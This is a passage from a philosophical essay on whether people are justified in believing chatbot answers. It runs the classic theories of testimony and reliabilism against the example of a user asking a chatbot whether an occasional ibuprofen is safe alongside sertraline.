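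Even veracity would not be enough, because it guarantees at most that a speaker's words match their thoughts, and a sincere person can be wrong about ibuprofen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alvin Plantinga, who follows Reid on this point, holds that testimony counts as evidence only because our tendency to trust suits an environment in which speakers generally tell the truth. Until very recently, all the speakers in that environment were people.

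Reid also thought the default was fairly weak. He says the natural authority of testimony is "very inconsiderable" compared with that of many disinterested witnesses who agree and cannot have colluded, whose testimony may become irresistible. Even a human stranger's word, on its own, would therefore give the person with the sore back only modest support.

### Coady's Martians

Coady objected to Hume that nobody could collect the evidence Hume asks for. He also offered a positive argument for trusting testimony, which draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation, the task of working out what speakers mean without a dictionary or translator.

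Imagine that we meet a group of Martians who make sounds to each other as things happen around them. One sound seems to go with rain. To conclude that it means "it's raining", we have to assume that the Martians mostly make it when it is in fact raining. If their sounds had no regular connection with their surroundings, we would have nothing to base a translation on. The argument then runs:

1. We understand what the members of some community say.
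2. Nobody could work out what a community's words mean unless its members' statements mostly fitted the facts.
3. So the statements of a community we understand are mostly true.
4. If a community's statements are mostly true, a hearer may believe one of them unless there is reason not to.
5. Therefore, a hearer may believe what the members of such a community say, unless there is reason not to.

Peter Graham, who gave the Spokane example, objected in an earlier paper that speakers can be intelligible and still mostly wrong. He imagines honest people who understand one another but whose perception or memory is so poor that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. They correctly call a cup in front of them a cup, so a visitor could learn their language from such sentences. The visitor would then understand what they said about last week or the next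 valley, though most of it would be false.

This seems to me a decisive objection to the claim that understanding requires statements to be generally true. It requires only enough true statements about things both speaker and hearer can see, but people mostly rely on testimony about things they can't see.

Shogenji, a reductionist, replies differently. If Coady is right that we can interpret people only if they are generally credible, then any observations that support our interpretation of their words also support their credibility. Even a young child who has learned to understand speech therefore has evidence for trusting it. On this view, Coady's argument helps Hume by showing where the evidence comes from. But a chatbot user gathered that evidence by learning their language from people, so it supports people's credibility, not the chatbot's.

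The user also never has to interpret the chatbot from scratch, because they read its reply as ordinary English. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses several accounts of what gives the words their ordinary meaning. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to things through the chains of communication described by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which each speaker picks up a name from earlier speakers. On his account, "ibuprofen" in the reply would refer to ibuprofen because the people who wrote the training text used the word for that drug. The essay denies that a model's words belong to these chains and appeals to its designers' intentions instead. Others hold that the output is neither true nor false in itself, and that we read a message into it much as people have read one into a rock formation that looks like a face.

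None of these accounts requires the model's statements to be mostly true. Suppose someone writes a program that randomly swaps the drug names in a set of medicine leaflets. The output would be grammatical, and a pharmacist would know what each sentence claimed, but most would be false. The words would keep their meanings because pharmacists, patients and the people who write leaflets still use them properly elsewhere. Coady's argument concerns the community that maintains a language, and a machine can produce sentences in the language without helping to maintain it.

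Coady's argument may still apply to the training text. If people's statements about everyday things are mostly true, their writing will contain many truths about things like rain and cups, and a model trained on it should usually get these right. The argument doesn't extend to claims about stomach bleeding, as Graham's example of imaginary people shows.

### Burge's argument from intelligibility

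Burge set out his argument in a 1993 paper called *Content Preservation*. It is the most promising of the three for machines, because it doesn't depend on human nature. Graham remarks that on Burge's account it makes no difference whether the source is a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob. In outline:

1. An intelligible statement that someone or something presents as true comes, on its face, from a rational source.
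2. A rational source is, on its face, a source of truth.
3. So an intelligible statement presented as true is, on its face, true.
4. Therefore, a hearer may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to.

"On its face" means further information can overturn the presumption. Burge thinks we can know the premises a priori, by reflecting on what intelligibility and rationality are, without observing how often speakers are right. He originally added that we could sometimes know things from testimony without relying on perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to regard this as a large mistake, since a hearer must first see or hear the words. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, notes that Burge still held that the reliability of testimony has a basis in reason.

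*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), a critical study of Burge, finds two separate defaults in his account. Hearers may rely on their own understanding of what was said and on the rationality of the source. The distinction rarely matters with human speakers, but a chatbot user can understand a reply perfectly and still wonder whether anything rational produced it.

Burge's reason for the first premise is that a statement presupposes beliefs and intentions, and a creature has these only if its dealings with the world are subject to norms of reason. For most of history, fluent new prose about medicine came from such creatures. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who receives an intriguing diagnosis from an AI model. To decide how far to trust it, she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments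 are related, or is merely parroting medical language. The paper adds that nobody can settle this for AI systems as a class, because the doctor has to distinguish between systems and between outputs. If that is right, she can't make the inference Burge allows, from the fact that the diagnosis makes sense to the conclusion that the model understands.

Burge's account could also cover machines in a second way, because he says that intelligible statements come from a rational source "or resource of reason". A machine might be a resource of reason without being rational itself. Burge considers this possibility in *Computer Proof, A Priori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). The best-known computer proof is that of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced it in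 the 1970s, and it was too long for anyone to check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that we know the theorem only empirically, much as we know the result of an experiment, but Burge disagreed.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about that program because it automated forms of reasoning that human mathematicians use. They argue that large language models are different. We lack access to how these models reach an answer, and this opacity makes it hard to gain mathematical knowledge from them in the same way. Attaching a proof-checker can remove the difficulty, since the checker also automates a form of human reasoning.

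In medicine, a rule-based interaction checker is a little like the older kind of program. It looks up two drugs in a list that specialists compiled, as a pharmacist might do with a book, and Burge could reasonably call it a resource of reason. But someone who receives a chatbot's reply doesn't know which human procedure, if any, the model followed to produce it, and no proof-checker exists for a claim like "An occasional tablet is fine".

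The 1998 paper also uses intelligible messages to argue for the existence of other minds. Human minds did contribute to a chatbot's reply, including those of the pharmacologists who wrote about sertraline and the engineers who built the system. But none of them wrote this reply or considered whether it was true for this patient. So the reply comes from rational sources in a sense, but that doesn't make it likely to be true.

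#### Whether rational sources tell the truth

Burge's second premise is open to question even for people, because it can be rational to lie. He replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. On his view, a person who lies for good practical reasons sets one function of reason against another, and we may presume that people aren't doing this unless we have grounds for suspicion.

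Graham agrees that reason has the function of giving the reasoner true beliefs, whatever the reasoner would like to be true. He doubts that it also has the function of giving other people true beliefs. Asserting something is an action, and people choose actions for practical reasons. Someone who lies to prevent a great harm may have weighed those reasons correctly. A chatbot's assertions depend on what its developer rewarded, and truth was only one of those things.

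Graham also points out that sincerity can't guarantee truth. He uses Goldman's distinction between conditional and unconditional reliability. Memory is conditionally reliable, because it gives back true beliefs only if true beliefs were stored. Testimony is similar, since much of what people tell us depends on what they have seen, and Burge now accepts that perception isn't reliable simply by its nature. Models reproduce their training text imperfectly, and even a perfect reproduction would be only as accurate as the text.

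A further objection is that a rational source may be malfunctioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to recognise something as testimony is perhaps to recognise that something has gone wrong if it is false, but that gives us no reason to assume that all has gone well. Burge might answer that we can ignore such possibilities, as we ignore the possibility that we are brains in vats. But his argument would work equally well in a world where speakers were usually unreliable, and it is implausible that people there would be entitled to assume that speakers were reliable.

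The objection is stronger against a language model, which can produce a false statement while generating probable words as its developer designed it to. Even if a chatbot's function is to give true answers, we can't infer that it usually does. Graham makes this general point about functions using rabbits, which may flee more often when there is no danger than when there is. Their danger-detection still does its job because it works often enough to keep them alive. Similarly, a commercial chatbot has to be right often enough to keep its customers, but that may not be often enough for someone using it to choose a painkiller.

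### Social norms and sanctions

Graham accepts that we may believe people by default, but he doubts Burge's explanation and looks for a better one in contingent facts about human social life. In a series of papers on trust and social norms, he proposes that people are reliable informants largely because their communities have norms of truthfulness. Most people absorb these norms as they grow up and follow them without calculation. They also know that others will think badly of them, or stop dealing with them, if they are caught misleading someone. This would explain why the woman from Spokane probably tells the truth to a person she will never see again.

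A chatbot has no comparable place in a community. Users can complain to it or mark a reply as bad, and the developer may later use these ratings in training. But the model doesn't lose friends or a licence, and its weights normally stay the same after a complaint. Training may give it a habit of truthfulness that resembles an absorbed norm. Whether it has done so for questions about medicines is an empirical question, and the user doesn't know the answer.

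The company that makes the chatbot does face sanctions. Customers can leave, journalists can publish embarrassing mistakes, and people who suffer harm can sue. This gives the company a reason to prevent errors, but mainly those that somebody notices and traces to its product. The benefits office, for example, may never complain about a summary that omits the decisive letter. Sanctions can also fall on users, as when a judge fined two lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT invented.

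Sanctions also work differently on a company than on a person. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice once may lose their livelihood, so they have a strong reason to be careful with each customer. If a chatbot gives the same advice in one conversation out of ten thousand, its maker may never hear of it, or may judge the product still good enough to sell. Many chatbots display an honest notice that they can make mistakes, but this leaves the checking to the user. A pharmacist who hung up such a sign would lose much of their customers' default trust.

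I expect the pressure on developers to be most useful for conspicuous questions, the sort reporters try on every new model. These may well include the interaction between two very common drugs, but probably not the same question about a patient with an old ulcer and three other prescriptions.

### The anonymous blogger and the alien diary

Many philosophers think that a default right to believe would make people gullible, even towards human speakers. Fricker gives the example of a statement by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader has no particular reason to doubt it and no reason to believe it. A default right would justify the reader in believing it anyway, which seems irresponsible to Fricker.

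Jennifer Lackey imagines that on your way home you see aliens from another planet drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Nothing you know counts against the report, but Lackey points out that you also have no reason to think that the aliens really use English, or that the text isn't ironic. She concludes that a hearer needs some positive reasons before believing what they are told.

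Some non-reductionists disagree. They think you may take the diary at face value, and that refusing without a reason to believe people is also a vice. Christopher Green compares the case with perception. In his example, you suddenly find yourself in an unfamiliar place and see objects through what looks like a window. For all you know, it could be a television screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green asks why you may not believe the diary if you may still believe your eyes.

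That is a good question to ask about the diary, but the comparison helps less with chatbots. A person who has learned that the "window" is a screen can no longer just believe that the objects are outside, and has to find out what the screen is showing. Similarly, chatbot users usually know that they are reading a program's output, even if they know little about how the program works.

Another objection to believing testimony by default adapts Laurence BonJour's argument about clairvoyance. Suppose someone has a clairvoyant power that happens to be reliable. Most people agree that this person shouldn't trust the power if they have evidence that it is unreliable. BonJour thinks they also shouldn't trust it if they have no evidence either way, and a critic can say the same of testimony. Green replies by citing the law of fraud. Courts hold that a victim who ignored clear warnings didn't justifiably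 rely on the fraudster, but they don't require the victim to have had evidence that the fraudster was reliable. The rule seems sensible, but one reason for it may be that a liar deserves to bear the loss more than the person they deceived. That reason has little bearing on whether the victim's belief was likely to be true, and it may not apply when a chatbot is wrong, because there may be no liar.

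The most practical reply is that trusting by default needn't mean trusting everything. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson hold that a hearer with a presumptive right to believe what a speaker says must still be sensitive to signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. Adam Carter uses a similar idea, which he takes from Graham, to defend default trust in ChatGPT. He suggests that users can filter out its false statements.

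Iizuka works out how much a filter could achieve. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and *b* the probability that the user judges a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers the user accepts are true (0.54/0.58). A discerning user can therefore get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source.

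However, the result depends on the user's discernment. If they judge correctly only half the time, 60% of their beliefs will be true, the same as if they had believed everything. If the chatbot's errors sound more convincing than its correct answers, and the user judges correctly only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 50%. Iizuka doesn't claim to know which case is closer to reality. He points out that chatbots' false statements may lack the cues that people's do, and that the ELIZA effect may lead users to apply a filter they developed for people.

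Children are even less able to filter out unreliable testimony. In Goldberg's view, a young child can learn from testimony partly because parents and teachers screen what reaches them. A child alone with a chatbot doesn't have that protection, and neither does an adult asking about a subject they know nothing about.

Like the blogger, the chatbot writes in our language about our world, so the user needn't wonder whether "ibuprofen" means ibuprofen. But the blogger has a person's inclination to tell the truth, while the process behind the chatbot's reply is about as unfamiliar to most users as the aliens' reasons for keeping a diary. If it would be rash to take a tablet on the blogger's word alone, it seems rash to take one on the chatbot's word alone.

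### How much of the default carries over

The default right to take words in their ordinary sense applies to a chatbot's words as fully as to a person's. Without any evidence about how the chatbot came to use English, a user may assume that its reply means what it appears to mean.

The right to believe the reply does not carry over in the same way, at least for an adult who knows what they are using. On Burge's framework, as Graham explains it, a way of forming beliefs gives us a default right to them if it is reliable in normal conditions. For understanding speech, these are roughly the conditions in which humans evolved language and in which each of us learned our own. The right can survive when conditions change without our noticing. Someone who writes to an online pharmacy and gets answers from a chatbot, while reasonably thinking that a pharmacist is typing, may still be entitled to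 believe them. But a person who opens a chatbot app knows that the conditions have changed.

The less informed person has the better claim to believe, odd as that may seem, and the same is true of accepting money. A shopkeeper who has never heard of forged notes may accept one in good faith, but a shopkeeper who knows that forgeries are common in the town has to look more closely.

The person with the sore back has some evidence that the chatbot's reply is true, but no general permission to believe it. Much of the training text was written by people who are mostly truthful, and the developer has reasons to avoid conspicuous mistakes, so the reply is more likely to be true than a sentence picked at random. That may be enough for someone deciding which café to try, but it isn't enough to settle whether a combination of drugs is safe. For questions like that, the user needs positive reasons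 to think the chatbot reliable, even if non-reductionists are right about human testimony.

If normal conditions include those in which a person learned to use language, they may differ for children who learn to talk and read partly with chatbots. Such children might one day have a default right to believe chatbots, just as we have one to believe people. On a view like Burge's, they would have it only if the chatbots they grew up with were in fact reliable.

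## Whether a model's output is testimony, an instrument reading or something else

The arguments for believing by default are about speakers, who can be sincere or insincere, and a chatbot may not be a speaker. If "An occasional tablet is fine" is more like a thermometer reading than a pharmacist's remark, the person with the sore back needs different reasons for believing it. Even a follower of Reid might then agree with Hume that the person needs evidence that the source is reliable.

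Philosophers usually ask more of someone who learns a fact from an instrument. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, compares three accounts. Keith Lehrer holds that the user must accept that the instrument and the theory behind it are trustworthy, and be able to answer objections. According to Ernest Sosa, we may trust our senses without a reason, but we need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, and we build up that basis by using the instrument and finding it accurate. Alan Millar requires less. On his account, a driver who recognises what a fuel gauge indicates can know that the tank is half full, because the amount of fuel causes the needle to point there. Freiman adds that if the causal chain is a black box to the driver, it can't be part of what justifies the belief.

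With testimony, unlike a gauge reading, we can question the speaker and blame them if the statement is false. Some philosophers think this is why we are entitled to believe what people tell us.

### Who answers for the reply

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the assurance view, which distinguishes telling someone a fact from merely giving them evidence of it. A photograph of a flooded cellar is evidence of a flood whether or not anyone meant you to see it. Someone who tells you the cellar has flooded takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and Moran holds that this gives you a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust, which a hearer may accept unless there is reason for distrust.

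On this view, a chatbot's reply is testimony only if someone or something takes responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the chatbot itself can't. Most writers on AI ethics accept that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady combine this premise with Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which asserting something means committing oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, and so can't really mean it. If asserting something requires this kind of commitment, and machines can't be responsible for their acts, then machines can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a chatbot's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches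 for it.

They think people overlook this "testimony gap" because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before we rely on it. That person needn't be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform well over time and that their peers respect their judgement. But if someone disputes an output, the person who vouched for the machine can't escape responsibility by blaming it.

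It is hard to say who vouches for the reply about ibuprofen. The developer's notice that its chatbot can make mistakes comes close to refusing to vouch for it, whatever a court might decide about liability. In the benefits office, the head may declare each caseworker responsible for their decisions. That would give the claimant someone to blame but no better reason to think the summary is complete, because none of the caseworkers has time to compare the summaries with the files. Sparrow and Flenady warn that such arrangements can also be unjust, because they make people answer for claims they could not vouch for.

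Löhr (2025) points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that an assertion creates commitments and entitlements between particular people, and argues that treating chatbots as somebody's proxies doesn't close the responsibility gap.

Still, an output can be evidence when nobody vouches for it, as one of Brandom's own examples shows. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the parrot is describing anything, but he allows us to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. If they are right, an output is evidence for anyone who knows that it reliably matches the facts, though no person has to defend it. A person can also take responsibility without being reliable. A pharmacist who guessed would be a poor source even if they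 willingly took the blame for mistakes.

### Fake testimony and cooperative speech

Elizabeth Fricker, who defended local reductionism, also denies that chatbots testify. In her 2023 Oxford talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*, she took face-to-face telling as the basic case of testimony and extended it to letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages, which all originate with people. She argued that ChatGPT and the voice of a satnav only mimic an intentional act of communication. She called their output "fake testimony" and asked whether this difference in kind affects how such output can spread information. Marchal and colleagues cite her 2025 paper, *On the metaphysical and epistemic contrasts between human and AI testimony*, among works claiming that AI systems lack justified beliefs and communicative intentions like ours.

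"Fake testimony" can still be worth believing. Fricker used the phrase in 2015 for automated announcements at railway stations, as Freiman (2024) recounts in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. She held that passengers don't lose their grounds for believing an announcement just because they find out that the voice is automated. That seems right about trains, where railway staff decide what the system may announce and passengers soon notice if the trains don't match. But when a chatbot tells a user that an occasional tablet is fine, nobody at its developer has decided that this is true.

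Some philosophers think it makes no difference whether a machine has intentions. Freiman and Boaz Miller asked in 2020 why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one, given that travellers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, answers that people typically pass on knowledge by cooperating, and that language models can't cooperate in the relevant sense. His argument is:

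1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to take the listener's goal in the conversation into account and act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make assertions, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions typically do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
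6. Therefore, present-day language models can't make assertions.

The second premise rests on the moral claim that we owe respect to any partner who shows it to us. The reason is that if two people are working together and only one takes trouble over the other's goals, the one who doesn't is freeloading. Almotahari thinks we owe language models no such respect, and infers that they have none for us. Someone who believes that a model does take account of users' goals could use the same moral claim to conclude that we owe it respect.

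The fifth premise describes an ideal that much human testimony falls short of. A witness who tells the truth only because he fears a perjury charge may not care about the person asking, but the court still learns what happened. Almotahari regards uncooperative speech as parasitic on a background of cooperation. But chatbots may be parasitic on the same background, since they learned from text written by largely cooperative people. He also allows that we might learn from a model as we do from a reliable clock, so his argument is no reason to disbelieve the reply about ibuprofen.

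*AI assertion* sets conditions that depend less on a speaker's attitudes. An entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can penalise it. A model that has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned fails the first condition, because its function is only to continue text. On this account, the model could come closer to asserting as its developer trained it further and people found ways to penalise it.

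### The creationist teacher and the eavesdropper

Two of Jennifer Lackey's examples test whether a hearer can learn something from a speaker who doesn't believe it or offers no assurance that it is true. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes a creationist schoolteacher who recognises that the scientific evidence is against her view. The teacher regards that view as a matter of faith and thinks she ought to teach the science, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this from her, even though she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

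If so, a chatbot's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent people from learning from it. But the teacher's mind still matters, because she has looked at the evidence and chosen to teach what it supports. Had she instead repeated whatever she had most often heard about human origins, her pupils would have learned the truth in some towns and a falsehood in others. One could also object that the pupils learn from biologists, with the teacher as a messenger. A chatbot could be a messenger too, but only if training preserves the message, which is much harder than teaching from a good textbook.

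In the other example, two colleagues think they are alone in the office. One tells the other that their boss is having an affair with an intern, and a third colleague overhears. If both listeners know equally much about the speaker's reliability, the eavesdropper seems just as justified in believing the story, though the speaker offered assurance only to the other listener. Lackey concludes that the assurance can't be what justifies the belief.

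Defenders of the assurance view can reply that only the colleague can complain that the speaker let them down if the story is false, and only the colleague can refer a challenger to the speaker. This is a real difference between the colleague and the eavesdropper, but it doesn't make the story more likely to be true. The example doesn't show whether a statement would be as credible if the speaker had offered assurance to nobody, because the eavesdropper benefits from whatever care the speaker took to get things right for the colleague.

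A chatbot user is a little like someone who overhears advice and thinks it was meant for them. The training text may include advice that pharmacists gave to other patients. "An occasional tablet is fine" could have been good advice for a healthy thirty-year-old who took no other medicine. Someone who overheard it in a pharmacy queue would realise it was meant for another patient, but a chatbot user with a sore back reads the same words as an answer to their own question.

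### A gauge or an expert

Treating a chatbot as an instrument avoids these questions about minds but raises others. The fuel in a tank moves the gauge's needle, whereas ibuprofen affects a chatbot's reply only through what people have written about it. At best, the reply is a reading of the literature, and it reflects the condition of the user's stomach only if the user has described it.

A mechanic can learn most of what there is to know about a fuel gauge by checking it with the tank empty, half full and full, but no test that short covers a chatbot. A chatbot's user also has to understand the reply to know which fact would make it true. Freiman rejects the instrument model partly for this reason. Its defenders discuss whether the device and our senses are reliable, but say little about statements in ordinary language.

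Scientists already depend on AI systems whose workings they can't follow. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that this is a problem, because researchers who don't understand each other's work ordinarily trust the colleagues who are accountable for it, and an AI system isn't accountable. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without such trust, and gives the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold2 makes one kind of prediction, and researchers can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have measured. The example shows that an accountable agent isn't always necessary, but it is weak evidence about a system that answers questions on every subject.

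Other philosophers compare AI systems with human experts, whose reasoning laypeople can't follow either. Eloïse Boisseau argues against this analogy in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026; abstract on PhilPeople). She denies that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust merely because both are somewhat opaque. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to describing such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Majszak and Sartori answer in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that the analogy is meant to show that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

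Boisseau seems right that opacity alone doesn't settle the question. A cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to a patient but not to other cardiologists, who can question it and notice mistakes. Majszak and Sartori can accept this, but defenders of the analogy then have to say who or what can do the same for an AI system. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, and so rejects the idea that people are obliged to rely on one just because it is highly accurate.

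There is some reason to think that something could be both an instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, observes that measuring instruments that learn from data now draw inferences that scientists used to draw, which makes it harder to distinguish instruments from agents. Accepting this doesn't require attributing much agency to the instruments.

### A category of its own

Freiman proposes a new category, "technology-based beliefs", which lets us acknowledge that the source isn't human while still attending to what the sentence claims. In his 2024 paper he traces the exclusion of machines from testimony to three common assumptions, that a testifier must have intentions, be open to assessment as a responsible agent, and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Lackey also reserves testimony for persons, a term she uses broadly enough to include some animals, although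 her definition counts an act of communication as testimony if people can reasonably take it to convey information.

Freiman therefore proposes the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that meet three conditions. The output has propositional content (it can be true or false), the system generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and people experience it as similar to a human's statement. The reply about ibuprofen qualifies, while a recording of a station manager's voice would apparently fail the second condition. These conditions identify the phenomenon well enough, but they don't establish when to believe it, since a program that gave random medical advice in good English would meet all three.

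Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, uses existing concepts such as testimony as models for AI systems, without revising them. Bell grants that these concepts may not fit the systems literally, but proposes reasoning about the systems as if they were testifiers. The method comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. For example, physicists compared gas molecules to billiard balls because both move and collide, and ignored the balls' colour. Such a comparison is useful for the properties that nobody has yet classified as shared or different, because they suggest what to investigate.

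Applied to chatbots, this approach starts from a similarity with human experts, which is that people form beliefs by reading the statements of both. It sets aside licences and shame, which chatbots lack. An expert's success on familiar questions often predicts success on unfamiliar ones, and whether the same is true of chatbots needs to be tested. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* treats Amber Ross's 2024 work on deferring to opaque AI systems as an example of this reasoning. The approach seems more useful than arguing about definitions, provided that nobody mistakes an untested resemblance for an established one.

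Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see no need for a special category for model output. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that systems like ChatGPT literally understand, believe, know and intend. They start from the observation that these systems answer questions, and argue that answering implies knowledge and knowledge implies belief. They reject the objection that a model "just" predicts words, because a low-level description of a system doesn't show what it lacks at a higher level. An abstract for the AAP (2026) conference of Australasian philosophers calls people who judge by outward properties "superficialists" and those who look to the underlying computation "deepists".

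Deepists will doubt that a model that produces a suitable sentence has answered in the sense that implies knowledge, particularly since models produce false sentences in the same way. Cappelen and Dever respond that people make mistakes too. The dispute matters less than it may seem for the person with the sore back, because a chatbot with beliefs could testify, but its beliefs about ibuprofen might still be false.

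*Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses a view at the opposite extreme, Ruyant's 2026 proposal to treat chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe. He limits the proposal to systems that don't learn from direct contact with the world, and grants that generated text becomes a real email or news report when people adopt it as their own.

### What a user should do differently

Someone who takes the reply as testimony should find out who is responsible for it. If a hospital runs the chatbot and its pharmacists take responsibility for the advice, the person with the sore back can ask them what they have checked and whether their checks cover a patient with an old ulcer. If nobody takes responsibility for the advice, another message from the chatbot saying that it is sure doesn't make up for that.

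The user of an instrument should find out which conditions it works in and stay within them. A kitchen scale, for example, may be accurate only up to five kilograms. For a chatbot, that means looking for tests on questions like one's own. Asking the same question again can expose inconsistent answers but may miss a consistent error, just as weighing flour twice won't reveal that a scale is always 50 grams out. Comparing the answer with that of a rule-based interaction checker is a better test, because the checker works differently and is less likely to share the chatbot's errors.

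Under Freiman's category, the user has to consider the sentence as well as the machine. A user who has seen good test results for general facts about medicines might accept the chatbot's warning about bleeding but not its statement that they can safely take a tablet tonight. If the reply is make-believe, the user should treat it as a draft and believe none of it until they have their own grounds or someone who knows the subject vouches for it.

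On any of these views, a user who repeats the reply to someone else is giving testimony in the full sense. Suppose the person with the sore back tells their sister, who also takes sertraline, that an occasional ibuprofen is fine. She will reasonably assume that they have grounds for the claim, so they should at least tell her that it came from a chatbot and that they haven't checked it.

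## Reliability that the user knows nothing about

Suppose the chatbot is right about combinations of medicines 98 times in 100, but the person with the sore back has no evidence of this. A follower of Hume would say that the chatbot's accuracy can't justify them in believing its reply, because they don't know about it. Reliabilists hold instead that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer knows this. If reliabilists are right, a user may be justified in believing a chatbot they can't assess, as long as it is accurate enough.

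### Goldman's process reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the view its classic form. He noticed that beliefs based on wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation seem unjustified, while those based on perception, memory or good reasoning seem justified. His explanation is that the first group of processes often leads to false beliefs, while the second mostly leads to true ones. This also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing they saw one than someone who glimpses it from far away, because a long look from close up leads to fewer mistakes.

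Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a process must be, since he thinks our ordinary idea of justification is vague about this. The process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also needn't be able to defend the belief. If someone learned on excellent evidence that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach but has since forgotten the evidence, Goldman would say their belief is still justified.

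Marchal and colleagues cite Goldman for the view that an AI system that reliably tracks the truth can produce justified outputs without understanding truth. It would then matter less whether a chatbot means or believes anything. But Goldman's theory is about people's beliefs, and it isn't obvious how a chatbot's accuracy enters into it. With some hesitation, he counted only events in the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. That excludes the chatbot's computations, so the process must be something that happens in the user, such as reading a reply and accepting it.

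Goldman also considered a person who believes whatever the Pope says. If the Pope were infallible, this habit would never lead to a false belief, yet Goldman thought we wouldn't call the beliefs justified. He suggested that the relevant processes must be able to work on inputs with any content, which rules out a habit defined by a single source. Believing whatever a certain chatbot says would fail the same test. The relevant process might instead be believing what one reads, and the chatbot's 98% reliability is weak evidence of how reliable that broader process is.

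Sanford Goldberg also takes the source into account. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), an informant forms a belief by sight, but not quite reliably enough for the belief to be justified. A hearer accepts the informant's word without making a mistake. Goldberg concludes that the informant's shortcomings make the hearer's belief unjustified too. He was writing about human informants, but one could extend the idea to chatbots by treating the process as running from the model's computation to the user's belief. Without some such extension, a chatbot's accuracy would hardly affect whether its users' beliefs are justified.

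### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour introduced his clairvoyance argument in 1980 as an objection to reliabilism, and critics also use it against default trust in testimony. He imagines Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against either the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day Norman comes to believe through this power that the President is in New York City. No image or feeling comes with the belief, and he has no other reason to hold it. Goldman's simple theory implies that the belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thinks it clearly isn't, since from Norman's point of view it is no better than a guess.

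Keith Lehrer made a similar objection in 1990 with the case of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and gives him thoughts about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, accepts this without wondering why, and never checks a thermometer. He is right, and nearly always would be, but Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature.

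Unlike Norman, a chatbot user knows where their belief came from and has probably heard that chatbots can be wrong. This makes it easier for them to investigate, but it isn't in itself a reason to believe the reply. A user who knows only that chatbots are sometimes right and sometimes wrong has little more reason to believe the reply than Norman has to hold his belief.

Truetemp's case is closer, because somebody built his source and may know how accurate it is. Suppose the surgeon tells him about the device but not about its accuracy. He then knows about as much as a typical chatbot user, and most of us would expect him to check a thermometer before relying on the device for anything important. The person with the sore back has no comparable way to check whether one tablet is safe for them.

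#### How reliabilists reply

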